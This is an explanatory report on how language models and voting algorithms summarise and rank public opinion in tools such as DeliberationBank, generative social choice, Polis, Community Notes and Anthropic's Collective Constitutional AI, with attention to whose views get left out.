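*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined whose views are left out of language-model summaries. It introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions, summaries and human ratings on ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the respondent's life. For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion. Five language models then produced 750 summaries from subsets of these 3,000 opinions.

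The team then recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each person wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their own perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

Asking people to rate every combination of opinion and summary would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these sets of judgements and kept 900 to test it. The model reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.125 equals one point on the original five-point scale.

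The team used this judge to compare 18 models, whose average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that, so the models made little use of the extra opinions in larger sets.

To study minority opinions more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on AI. They identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who answered yes. Second, they used outlier detection, giving each opinion coordinates for its meaning, as the Habermas Machine team did, and looking for opinions that were further from their neighbours than those neighbours were from each other. On tariffs, the researchers ran this search separately among people who expected good effects,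 people who expected bad effects and people who were unsure, and counted the most unusual tenth of each group as the minority.

Both kinds of minority scored lower on representativeness than everyone else:

| Opinions | How the study chose the group | Gap on the 0–1 scale | Gap in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Self-report | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| AI | Self-report | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
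| Tariffs | Outlier detection | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| AI | Outlier detection | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| All ten questions, 300 opinions each | Outlier detection | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| All ten questions, 300 opinions each | Random selection | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The random selection is a control, and it shows that comparing a small group with the rest doesn't create a gap by itself. The control gave similar results on the two larger sets, at 0.001 to 0.002. Across the ten questions, the gap for outliers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, so choosing a better one among them would have made little difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

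The two methods mostly identified different people. Fewer than one in ten of the people identified by either method appeared in both groups. The published figures imply that on tariffs about 18 of the 1,000 respondents were in both, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One outlier argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help brew kombucha, but neither considered their opinion a minority one. Some people who did see themselves as a minority gave fairly common answers, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. The researchers suggest that summaries neglect self-reported minorities because those respondents write with less confidence, and neglect outliers because models concentrate on the dominant patterns.

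Neither method identifies people on the less popular side of a question, which was the definition of a minority in the Habermas Machine experiments. On tariffs, the outliers were people with unusual reasons for a position that many others shared. The study therefore can't show whether summaries neglect the less popular side.

### How far to trust the scores

All of these gaps depend on DeliberationJudge's predictions, which correlate only moderately with people's ratings. On topics it was trained on, the correlation was about 0.48 overall and 0.50 for representativeness, so its scores explain about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. General-purpose language models did worse. None exceeded 0.4 when given only the human raters' guidelines. The best result with worked examples was 0.42, for GPT-5 on representativeness. Some of the shortfall may come from the human ratings, since two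 people with similar opinions can reasonably rate the same summary differently.

Random errors by the judge would largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of opinions, but a consistent error would not. The judge learned mostly from common opinions and might give low scores to unusual or hesitant ones whatever the summary contains. The random control doesn't rule this out, because randomly chosen people write mostly ordinary opinions. A better check would be to add a minority view to a summary and see whether its author's score rises, or to ask the minority respondents themselves.

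The judge's correlation with people fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, depending on the quality it was predicting, on two topics outside its training: school phone bans and flexible working. This matters more for any council that wants to use the judge on its own consultation than for the results on tariffs and AI, which were both training topics.

The study also shows only what models omit by default, because their instructions called for an overall summary and did not mention including minority views. It included no human-written summaries for comparison, and officials working by hand might omit just as many rare opinions.

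The paper's introduction lists order bias, a tendency to favour opinions according to their place in the input, among the problems it identified, but its results section reports no meaningful effect of order. In a test described in the appendix, two models summarised the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on AI, and the researchers compared the average representativeness of opinions at each position in the list. The scores varied without a consistent trend. Two models are too few to rule out order effects in general, but the paper contains no evidence of them.

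The findings on minorities have still influenced the debate. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) list automated synthesis as one mechanism that could make mass deliberation affordable. But they describe preserving minority perspectives as a "non-trivial demand", because these views are often under-represented in both models' training data and their summaries.

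### A slate with guaranteed shares

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed giving groups a right to part of the output. Their method produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. If a slate of five statements represents 100 people, each statement represents 20 of them, and any 20 people who share a view are entitled to one.

The method uses a language model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and to write the statement that would best satisfy a given number of people within a larger group. In the example, the model looks for the statement that 20 of the 100 people would rate most highly, measured by the lowest rating among the 20. The process adds this statement to the slate, removes the 20 people who like it best, and repeats with the remaining 80, so that after five rounds everyone has a statement.

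Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Match each of n people to one of k statements, with n/k people per statement, and let uᵢ(s) be person i's rating of statement s. The slate breaks the guarantee if there is a group of at least n/k people, a statement s and a rating level θ such that:

- uᵢ(s) is at least θ for everyone in the group, and
- everyone in the group rates the statement they were matched to below θ.

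To see why the process satisfies this guarantee, suppose 20 people would all give some statement the top rating. While all 20 remain, the process could choose that statement, so whatever it chooses must be rated just as highly by whichever 20 people it removes. The first member of the group to be removed therefore gets a top-rated statement, which is enough to satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee is weaker than it first sounds, because the other 19 are then too few to claim a statement and might end up with ones they like much less.

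Proportional slates also protect only sizeable groups that agree among themselves. With five statements, a view needs the support of 20% of participants to claim one, and a view held by 2% would need a slate of 50. The outliers in DeliberationBank would gain little, because each was unusual in a different way and they had no shared statement to claim.

The proof assumes that the model can read everyone's opinions at once, predict every rating perfectly, and find the best of all possible statements. Fish and colleagues show that if the model could read only 16 of the 100 people at a time, no number of attempts would guarantee a representative slate, because it could keep returning statements that suit each small batch and never find the ones with broad support. This result relies on contrived cases in which almost any set of people has its own statement that pleases them and nobody else. If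 real opinions have more structure, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't grow with the number of participants.

### What the pilots found

In August 2024, the team tried the method on abortion policy, using GPT-4o. They recruited 100 US residents who matched the population in gender and 2020 vote. Participants described their views at length and rated five example statements. The model's predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it predicted their order correctly 87% of the time.

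Three of the five statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

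Any reasonably varied slate will look better than it is if people are matched to statements after they have rated them. A more informative comparison is with a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the opinions. The figure for that slate was 78 out of 100, only slightly lower than for the elaborate process.

Fish and colleagues could not prove that the real slate was proportional, because nobody can test it against every possible statement. Instead, they searched each slate for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the rival slate. The largest such group had five members when they tested their own slate and nine when they tested the single-prompt one, fewer than the 20 needed to violate proportionality. An earlier pilot used the same approach to represent American views on chatbot personalisation.

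*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up paper, works out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If the model's predictions can be off by up to β points, a group may end up with statements as much as 2β points worse than the one its members share. If the statements it writes attract only half the support that the best ones would, a group needs 40 people instead of 20 for the guarantee to cover it. No method can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β, but slates in simulations usually did much better. β is the largest error the model ever makes, so it must have been higher than the average error of 0.93 in the abortion pilot.

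The follow-up also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word budget. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would represent everyone but make opinion look evenly divided. The revised guarantee therefore gives the majority view nine-tenths of the words.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each reviewer's share of the text was two words, and each resident's was four. PROSE's slates of statements had the highest average score on all four sets, and their lead was statistically significant in 14 of 16 comparisons with simpler methods. The scores came from GPT-4o, which had also written the statements under different instructions, rather than from reviewers or residents.

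### Speaking for people who are absent

A summary or slate can represent only people who took part. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested whether a language model could supply some of the missing views. Their tool listened to a discussion, invented three people whom the decision might affect, and wrote objections and questions on their behalf. They tried it at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability with 19 student volunteers, most of whom already cared about the subject.

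Small groups of students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts, then half an hour using the tool. It often invented local business owners and university maintenance staff. Two groups adopted versions of its questions about the cost to small businesses, so the tool had some power over the agenda. But the students rejected most of its questions, which several found too general or already on their list. On average, they rated the tool 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.42 for the usefulness of its questions.

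The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability after the assembly than before it. Fulay and Roy do not attribute this change to the tool, because the trial had no control group and the students had spent the day in other discussions.

Some students had reservations about the idea itself. One warned that it could stifle diversity by "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that the tool list missing points instead of inventing people. Others liked the detailed biographies because they made the concerns feel real. A facilitator proposed presenting the exercise openly as role-play. Fulay and Roy say they never asked business owners or university staff whether the tool had represented them well.

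Under the removal test, the people such a tool is meant to represent have no influence. It would produce the same objections even if every shopkeeper near the campus changed their mind. Its predictions may also be wrong in a consistent direction. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments with real ones in US rulemaking, where federal agencies must invite comments from the public. In the real comments, industry groups wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. Procedure was the subject of 60% of the claims in the model-written comments, compared with 16% in the human ones, and only 0.8% of the model-written claims drew on experience. Simulated stakeholders seem least able to supply the personal testimony that Sanders wanted deliberation to make room for.

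### Tracing a summary to its sources

In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for governments that use AI to process public input. Summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and let readers trace claims back to the evidence. The people whose views are summarized should be able to contest the summaries, and the connection between what the government heard and what it decided should be clear.

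Checking quotations is the easiest part to automate. The Italian parliamentary system in *Who Speaks Matters* requires every quotation to match a passage in the official transcript word for word, which prevents invented ones. But this check can't detect omissions. To find those, someone has to check whether the summary covers each answer. Officials using a tool like Consult could publish the number of answers that fitted no theme and let respondents see how the model had labelled theirs. Even a judge as imprecise as DeliberationJudge might help find omissions if officials read the answers it scored lowest.

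For slates, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's. The organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no large enough group that the slate had failed to represent. Participants could then block an unrepresentative slate without having to trust the model's predictions, but they would have to return and read much more.

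## Polis and Community Notes: scoring statements by agreement across opposed groups

Participants in Polis and Community Notes write the contributions themselves, and software favours those supported by people who usually disagree with each other. Researchers often call this bridging. A statement with moderate support on both sides of a dispute can outrank one that a large majority strongly supports and a small group rejects. This protects small groups from being outvoted, but it also makes a person's influence depend on where the software places them relative to other participants.

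### How Polis sorts people into groups

Polis is an open-source website for public consultation. An organiser poses a question and participants answer it in statements of up to 140 characters. They vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements but can't reply to them. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the UK have used Polis, and Anthropic has used it to collect public input on rules for its language models.

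In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method they developed. The software puts votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some statements, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out participants who voted on fewer than seven statements.

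With 100 statements, each participant has 100 coordinates, too many to plot, so Polis reduces them to two by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. Filling empty cells with averages pulls people with few votes towards the centre of the map. To correct this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.

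A clustering method called k-means then divides the map into groups. It assigns each participant to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, then repeats both steps. Polis tries dividing participants into two, three, four and five groups, and picks the number that best combines similarity within groups with difference between them.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that principal component analysis is not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that k-means is not an obviously sound way to make sense of a debate. The map can also leave out much of the variation in votes. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, its two directions captured 22% and 6.2% of that variation, leaving out about 72%. Two people placed close together on such a map may therefore disagree about many things.

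The number of groups in a Polis report is less certain than it looks. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 of them. The recalculated number matched the one Polis had reported in only 70 cases. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine. The numbers differ mainly because Polis updates its groups continuously and starts each calculation from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect which group a person is placed in. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated groups are more correct. Polis also never considers fewer than two groups, so it looks for a division even when there is none worth reporting.

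### The consensus score

For each statement, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group would agree with it, then multiplies these probabilities together:

score = product over all groups of (agrees in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The Polis paper gives the same formula under the name "group-aware consensus". Other sources call it "group-informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains more loosely as a high estimated probability of approval both within and outside any group. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score. The added 1 and 2 set the probability to one half when nobody in a group has voted.

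Suppose Polis has found one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement X has 90 supporters in the large group and 4 in the small one, while statement Y has 60 and 15. X has more supporters overall, 94 to 75, but Y has the higher consensus score. Now suppose someone adds 15 accounts that agree with X and reject Y.

| Situation | Score of X | Score of Y |
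|---|---|---|
| Original votes | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 15 accounts join the small group | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 15 accounts join the large group | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The accounts reverse the order if they are in the small group but not the large one. The effect of an honest vote also depends on the group. If one member of the small group switches from rejecting X to supporting it, X's score rises by 0.041. The same switch in the large group raises it by 0.002, about one-eighteenth as much. A single vote changes the score most in a group where few others support the statement.

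The example holds the clusters fixed, but Polis would redraw them as new votes arrived. To join the small group, the accounts would first have to vote like its members on other statements, and enough of them might shift the boundary between the groups. An organiser who displays the map during voting makes infiltration easier, because the interface lists the statements that best distinguish each group. Extra accounts can also be easy to create, because Polis in its basic form identifies participants by a browser cookie, and anyone who clears the cookie can return as a new participant. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the analysis because of doubts about the integrity of their votes.

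Redrawing the groups can change the scores even if every vote stays the same. If Polis split the large group into two halves with identical opinions, Y's score would fall from 0.43 to 0.26 and X's from 0.20 to 0.18, shrinking Y's lead. The large group's opinion would enter the product twice, which gives it more weight. People can disagree about the right number of groups, and that choice affects whose agreement counts more.

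The formula also gives odd results when few people have voted. With two groups, a statement that nobody has seen scores 0.25, higher than X, which has 94 supporters out of 120. Officials who rank statements by this score also need to check how many votes each one received.

### Who controls the statements

Organisers usually start a conversation with seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. In the conversations Gelauff studied, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening seeds and could show them to participants first. In the median conversation, these seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the end, and in 61% of conversations the organiser added more after voting had begun.

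Opening seeds were more divisive than participants' own statements, with disagreements making up 29.4% of the votes on seeds and 17.0% of the votes on participants' statements. Polis builds its map from the differences between people's votes, so a few divisive seeds could have a large effect on the groups it finds. If an organiser seeds a transport consultation with statements about cyclists, the main division Polis finds may be between cyclists and drivers, though residents might have divided differently over bus fares.

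Moderators decide which statements other participants can see. Under strict moderation, a statement stays hidden until a moderator approves it. Otherwise it appears immediately and a moderator can remove it later. Roughly half of the conversations with a known policy used strict moderation. Moderators rejected about 45% of all submitted statements, but large conversations account for much of this figure, and moderators rejected a far smaller share in the typical conversation. Polis does not notify participants of moderators' decisions on their statements.

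Gelauff looked for signs that moderators were removing unpopular opinions. Among statements with at least ten votes, the rejected ones had 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements that stayed. Most of this difference was due to more people passing, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests that moderators mainly removed statements people found confusing or irrelevant. But the test covers only statements that participants could vote on, so it can't detect bias in what strict moderators kept hidden from the start.

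Even removing duplicates can change the result. In the Uber consultation, moderators cut nearly 200 statements to 98, partly by dropping those that repeated a sentiment already expressed. Small and colleagues note that several ideas with wide support became divisive when phrased differently. For example, opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A moderator who treated these statements as duplicates and kept only the one about manners would have removed a point of agreement.

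Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next. In 2018 it replaced a purely random order with a weighted draw. Each statement's weight is:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the estimated shares of agreements and passes, S is the number of votes so far, and E is the statement's distance from the centre of the map, which is large for statements that separate people. The last term starts at 9 and falls towards 1, so new statements have an early chance to receive votes.

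This formula gives the first people who vote on a statement considerable influence over what later participants see. If two statements are equally far from the centre and have ten votes each, one that everybody accepted is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everybody rejected. After 30 votes the ratio is 961. Broadly unpopular ideas soon disappear from view, which saves participants' time but leaves less evidence about what the public opposes. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made all statements equally likely to appear. Gelauff suggests using this period as a natural experiment on how much the weighting matters.

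Keeping the list of statements short makes exposure more equal. In conversations with few statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations. Both kinds took people just under four minutes. At 15%, a group of 20 would provide about three votes on each statement, and one person could move the group's estimated agreement by 20 percentage points. A short list makes each statement's score more reliable, but it leaves the organiser in charge of what people discuss and gives them less room to add new ideas.

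### Early statements and old votes

Statements submitted early have more time to collect votes than later ones. Small and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that early participants never see later statements unless they come back. In Gelauff's data, only 8.5% of participants returned after a gap of at least an hour, although some returning visitors may have been counted as new because their browser cookies were gone.

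A vote can therefore stay on record after the voter's opinion changes. A resident who votes against a new bus lane might change her mind after reading a neighbour's argument for it, but her vote remains a disagreement unless she revises it. When Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis in 2018, people who returned saw only statements written since their last visit. They could add a statement that reflected a new opinion, but their old votes would still help determine which group Polis put them in.

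Polis records everyone as agreeing with the statements they submit, without asking them, so even a writer's own vote can be wrong. Gelauff used people's earlier votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements. Of the 6,980 statements for which this was possible, he predicted that the writer did not agree with 18.5%. Some of these are probably prediction errors, but people may also submit a view they oppose to see how others respond.

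Polis shows opinion accumulated over the whole conversation and does not measure it separately before and after. If two groups seem to come closer together, the standard votes don't show whether participants persuaded one another, later arrivals held different views, or the software changed the set of statements people saw.

### vTaiwan and the regulation of Uber

In 2015, activists and civic technologists in Taiwan used Polis for a consultation on whether and how Uber should operate. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process set up after the Sunflower Movement protests to involve the public in making regulations. Facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to attract a more varied group. Nearly 2,000 people took part, but only about 100 wrote statements. Moderators removed some statements and Polis dropped people who had cast fewer than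 seven votes, which left 1,238 participants.

The participants divided into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. Members of both groups wanted safe rides, liability insurance and fair regulation. In one widely supported statement, participants asked the government to evaluate and supervise taxis better so that they could match Uber's quality. Surveying people only on whether to allow Uber would have revealed the division but not these shared demands, which a regulator could use.

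Small and colleagues report that Polis has directly affected legislation and describe vTaiwan as its most consequential use by a government. They developed Polis, so they have an interest in this account. Participants also later met face to face before officials drafted laws, so Polis was one influence among several. Taxi companies and Uber might have settled on insurance requirements without it. As in Camden, only a comparison with the government's earlier plans could isolate Polis's contribution.

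### Bowling Green and Warren County

Bowling Green has used Polis twice. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* describes the 2018 conversation, in which over 2,000 people submitted more than 600 statements and voted nearly 250,000 times. Participants disagreed about immigration and LGBTQ rights but agreed on much else, including traffic, job training and government accountability.

The larger exercise, What Could BG Be?, ran from February 14 to March 17, 2025, and asked residents of the surrounding Warren County what the area should be like in 2050. According to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times. The exercise collected 3,940 ideas, according to *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* by Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped run the project.

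Participants spread their million votes over so many ideas that the average idea received votes from only 263 people, about 3% of those taking part. Each participant cast 131 votes on average. Participants were self-selected and made up around 5% of the county's population. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check whether renters, older people or immigrants were missing.

The next stage gave more influence to far fewer people. About 100 local leaders and volunteers, working in eight groups on subjects such as housing and tourism, combined the results with their own brainstorming. A consultancy and a steering committee then condensed the groups' recommendations into nine initiatives. The *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented these initiatives to the county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, on April 30, 2026.

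Some initiatives, such as developing the riverfront and looking for new approaches to housing and transport, match subjects that residents raised often, according to the public report. The first initiative, though, is to tell a consistent story about the region and coordinate its branding. This has some basis in the conversation, since residents submitted 237 ideas on community pride and image. The plan also aims to attract technology companies, although residents had only mildly supported promoting the area as a tech hub and had disliked branding centred on AI. The volunteers were entitled to use their own judgement, but an idea's inclusion in the plan is poor evidence that it came from residents' votes.

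The county has started to use the material in planning. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) calls the April document the basis for a new comprehensive plan, which will guide land use and development. The commission expects the final version by the end of 2027, after more public input (*Reflection on 2025*). The vote has clearly influenced what officials and volunteers discuss, but its effect on zoning and spending will not be known until the county makes those decisions.

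The project also inspired a national follow-up called We the People. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that it involved around 2,500 Americans, chosen at random from every congressional district and balanced by age, race, party and education. This limits self-selection better than an open website can, although people can still decline the invitation.

### Adding language models to Polis

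The original Polis method uses only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it needs no language model and works the same way in any language. But people must read the statements to find out what the groups agree about. Gelauff recounts that in 2023 Christopher Small and other members of the Polis team considered using language models alongside the existing system to help facilitate conversations, moderate statements and summarise results.

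A model that summarises can leave out a view after people have voted on it, but a model that moderates can stop anyone from voting on a statement. Moderation errors would be especially hard to notice because Polis doesn't tell people when it rejects their contributions. An organiser could reduce this risk by having a person review the model's suggested rejections and publishing the reasons for them.

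Bowling Green used a model mainly to sort and summarise ideas. Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote parts of the public report. Jigsaw says this produced usable findings in minutes instead of months. The report marks AI-written summaries with an asterisk and advises readers to verify its conclusions before basing decisions on them. It also said the full data would be public, so a resident could look up an idea and its votes without relying on the summary. This would make errors easier to find than in a consultation that publishes only themes.

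Other developers have changed the mathematics or the order of voting. The program Red Dwarf recreates the Polis calculations and now finds the opinion groups for two related platforms, Agora and Voxit. Agora also lets participants choose which statements to vote on. This reduces the software's control over the agenda but may concentrate votes on statements that already look interesting.

Some evidence suggests that choosing statements differently would make people feel better represented. In a randomised trial that Gelauff describes, Venkat (2024) showed a nationally representative sample either a Polis summary or one from another algorithm. People felt better represented by a method from computational social choice, the study of voting rules as algorithms, than by Polis. The slates in *Generative Social Choice* come from the same field and guarantee sizeable groups a share of the text, whereas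 the Polis consensus score lets any group's strong disapproval push a statement down the list.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes applies bridging to fact-checking on the social network X. Its users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. The system launched in 2021 as Birdwatch.

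Unlike Polis, Community Notes doesn't need to divide people into separate groups. It places each rater and each note on a scale of viewpoints, which it infers from patterns in the ratings. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the model, which predicts how rater u will rate note n as:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept, iᵤ, is high for people who tend to rate notes as helpful whatever their viewpoint. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is its intercept, iₙ, which is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other terms.

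*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note counts as helpful if it scores at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it scores −0.08 or below, while notes in between need more ratings. When fitting the model, the software penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, with coefficients of 0.15 and 0.03. The model therefore attributes ratings to shared viewpoint where it can, and attributes only the remainder to the note itself.

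A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and their viewpoints are either −1 (left) or +1 (right). A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. With the raters' values held fixed and the penalties added to the average squared error, the best-fitting scores are:

| Ratings of one note | Share rating it helpful | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
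| 10 helpful on the left, 10 unhelpful on the right | 50% | 0.26 | No |
| The same, plus 20 helpful on the left | 75% | 0.26 | No |
| The same as the first row, plus 5 helpful on the right | 60% | 0.40 | Yes |

Twenty more supporters on the left add almost nothing to the score, because the model attributes their ratings to their shared viewpoint. Five supporters on the right are enough to get the note shown, although fewer people approve of it overall than in the second row. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold as requiring high predicted ratings from both camps. In this example, the note passed with support from a third of the right, so a note can pass even when most of one camp rejects it.

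Community Notes places viewpoints on a single scale to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in sparse data for real ones). X expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. With one scale, agreement between left and right can count as broad support even if the note divides people by religion, country or profession. A minority that doesn't differ from the majority on the main scale gets no special protection.

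### Which notes appear, and for how long

Requiring cross-group support keeps many notes from being shown publicly. *Birdwatch* found that most notes in its early data were highly polarised, with support coming mainly from one side. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) confirms that X doesn't display notes scoring below 0.4. The main benefit of the requirement is that one political camp can't use its numbers to attach notes to its opponents' posts. Agreement between camps is evidence that a note is useful, but an accurate note may never appear if it concerns a fact that one side refuses to accept.

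A small number of people also do much of the rating. In data from the initial rollout, the average rater had given 21 ratings but the median rater only eight. The average note had ten ratings and the median note four. *Birdwatch* describes the resulting estimates as noisy. With so few ratings, a note's outcome can depend on which active users happen to find it. These figures may no longer hold, but any system that relies on volunteers will tend to give more influence to people with more time.

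Scores change as new ratings come in. The note in the last row of the table is just above the threshold, and one more "unhelpful" rating from the right would lower its score to 0.39 and hide it. A note can also appear or disappear without receiving any new ratings, because the software estimates each rater's viewpoint from all the notes they have rated. If a rater starts to agree more often with the other side, their earlier ratings count differently too.

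In Polis, a person who changes sides may stay in the wrong group because of their old votes. Community Notes has a related problem, because its model treats a real change of mind as evidence about the viewpoint the person has held all along. People who read a note before it disappears may also keep the impression it gave them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reproduces the selection algorithm to study these changes in note status.

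### Coordinated rating

Under the bridging rule, a campaign gains nothing by recruiting ever more supporters on its own side, but it does gain by appearing to have supporters on the other side. In the example, five accounts on the right were enough to publish a note that the left liked and the right mostly disliked. To be placed on the right, the accounts would first have to rate other notes as people on the right do, misreporting their own views to gain influence later.

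Suppressing a popular note would take more accounts. If all 20 original raters had found the note helpful, its score would be 0.70, and it would take 18 unhelpful ratings from the right to bring it below 0.40. Notes near the threshold would be much easier to suppress, so attackers could concentrate on those. They might need to keep a note hidden only for the few hours when most people see the post.

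*Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists defences that X adds to the core model: software that detects groups of accounts that rate notes together, a model that tries to predict when a note's status will reverse, and a waiting period to collect more ratings before a provisionally helpful note appears. Its analysis leaves these out and concentrates on the core model, which many such systems share. A weakness there should seriously concern a platform that copies only the core model, but it does not establish that the same attack would succeed on X.

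Members of a small community may rate the same notes in the same way because they share knowledge that others lack, such as the meaning of a phrase in their language. If a system for detecting coordination treated them as a coordinated group, it would reduce their influence just when they had something useful to add. X could limit this harm by telling people when it discounts their ratings and letting them appeal.

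### Notes written by AI

X also accepts notes from AI writers. They can influence which notes are considered but cannot vote, so human raters still decide which notes appear. People with different viewpoints must support a note before everyone sees it, which is not required of the explanations that X's chatbot Grok gives when users ask about a post.

An AI writer can produce notes much faster than people can rate them. If volunteers have thousands of extra notes to rate, each note may receive fewer ratings, and notes written by people could go unseen for longer. Limiting how many unrated notes an AI writer can have at once would protect raters' attention, as would letting it submit more only after its earlier notes have been rated well.

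The developer of an AI note writer could also use the rating model to choose a note's wording. The developer could generate many versions, predict how raters on each side would respond, and submit the one with the highest expected score, much as the Habermas Machine selects its group statements. This could make accurate corrections acceptable to more people, but it could also favour notes that leave out a true but unwelcome detail or sound more certain than the evidence allows. Raters can only judge the version they see, so checks on accuracy would have to be separate from the score.

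## Public input to the rules of chatbots at Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers have also used the Polis consensus score to choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each publish a document describing how their models should behave, called a constitution at Anthropic and the Model Spec at OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges in a short brief, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that a small number of developers set the models' values, with little opportunity for public input. Both companies have tried asking groups of about 1,000 people what the rules should be.

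### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran its experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a set of written principles, called a constitution. A language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic then trains the chatbot to produce responses like the ones picked. CIP found the method promising because written principles let developers steer a model directly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the choices of paid raters, which guide ordinary preference training.

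For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. To qualify, people had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The team had received more spam in pilots without this filter.

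The filter excluded people who take no interest in AI, though they may still have to deal with a chatbot when their bank or employer introduces one. The team expected the filter to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of a product is a much weaker condition than following the news about it and having discussed it recently.

Participants voted on proposed rules in a modified version of Polis, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed about three-quarters of the statements, including duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals they considered irrelevant. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model that ability. The reason is sensible, but some participants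 may have wanted the company to build the ability, and the process did not accommodate such requests.

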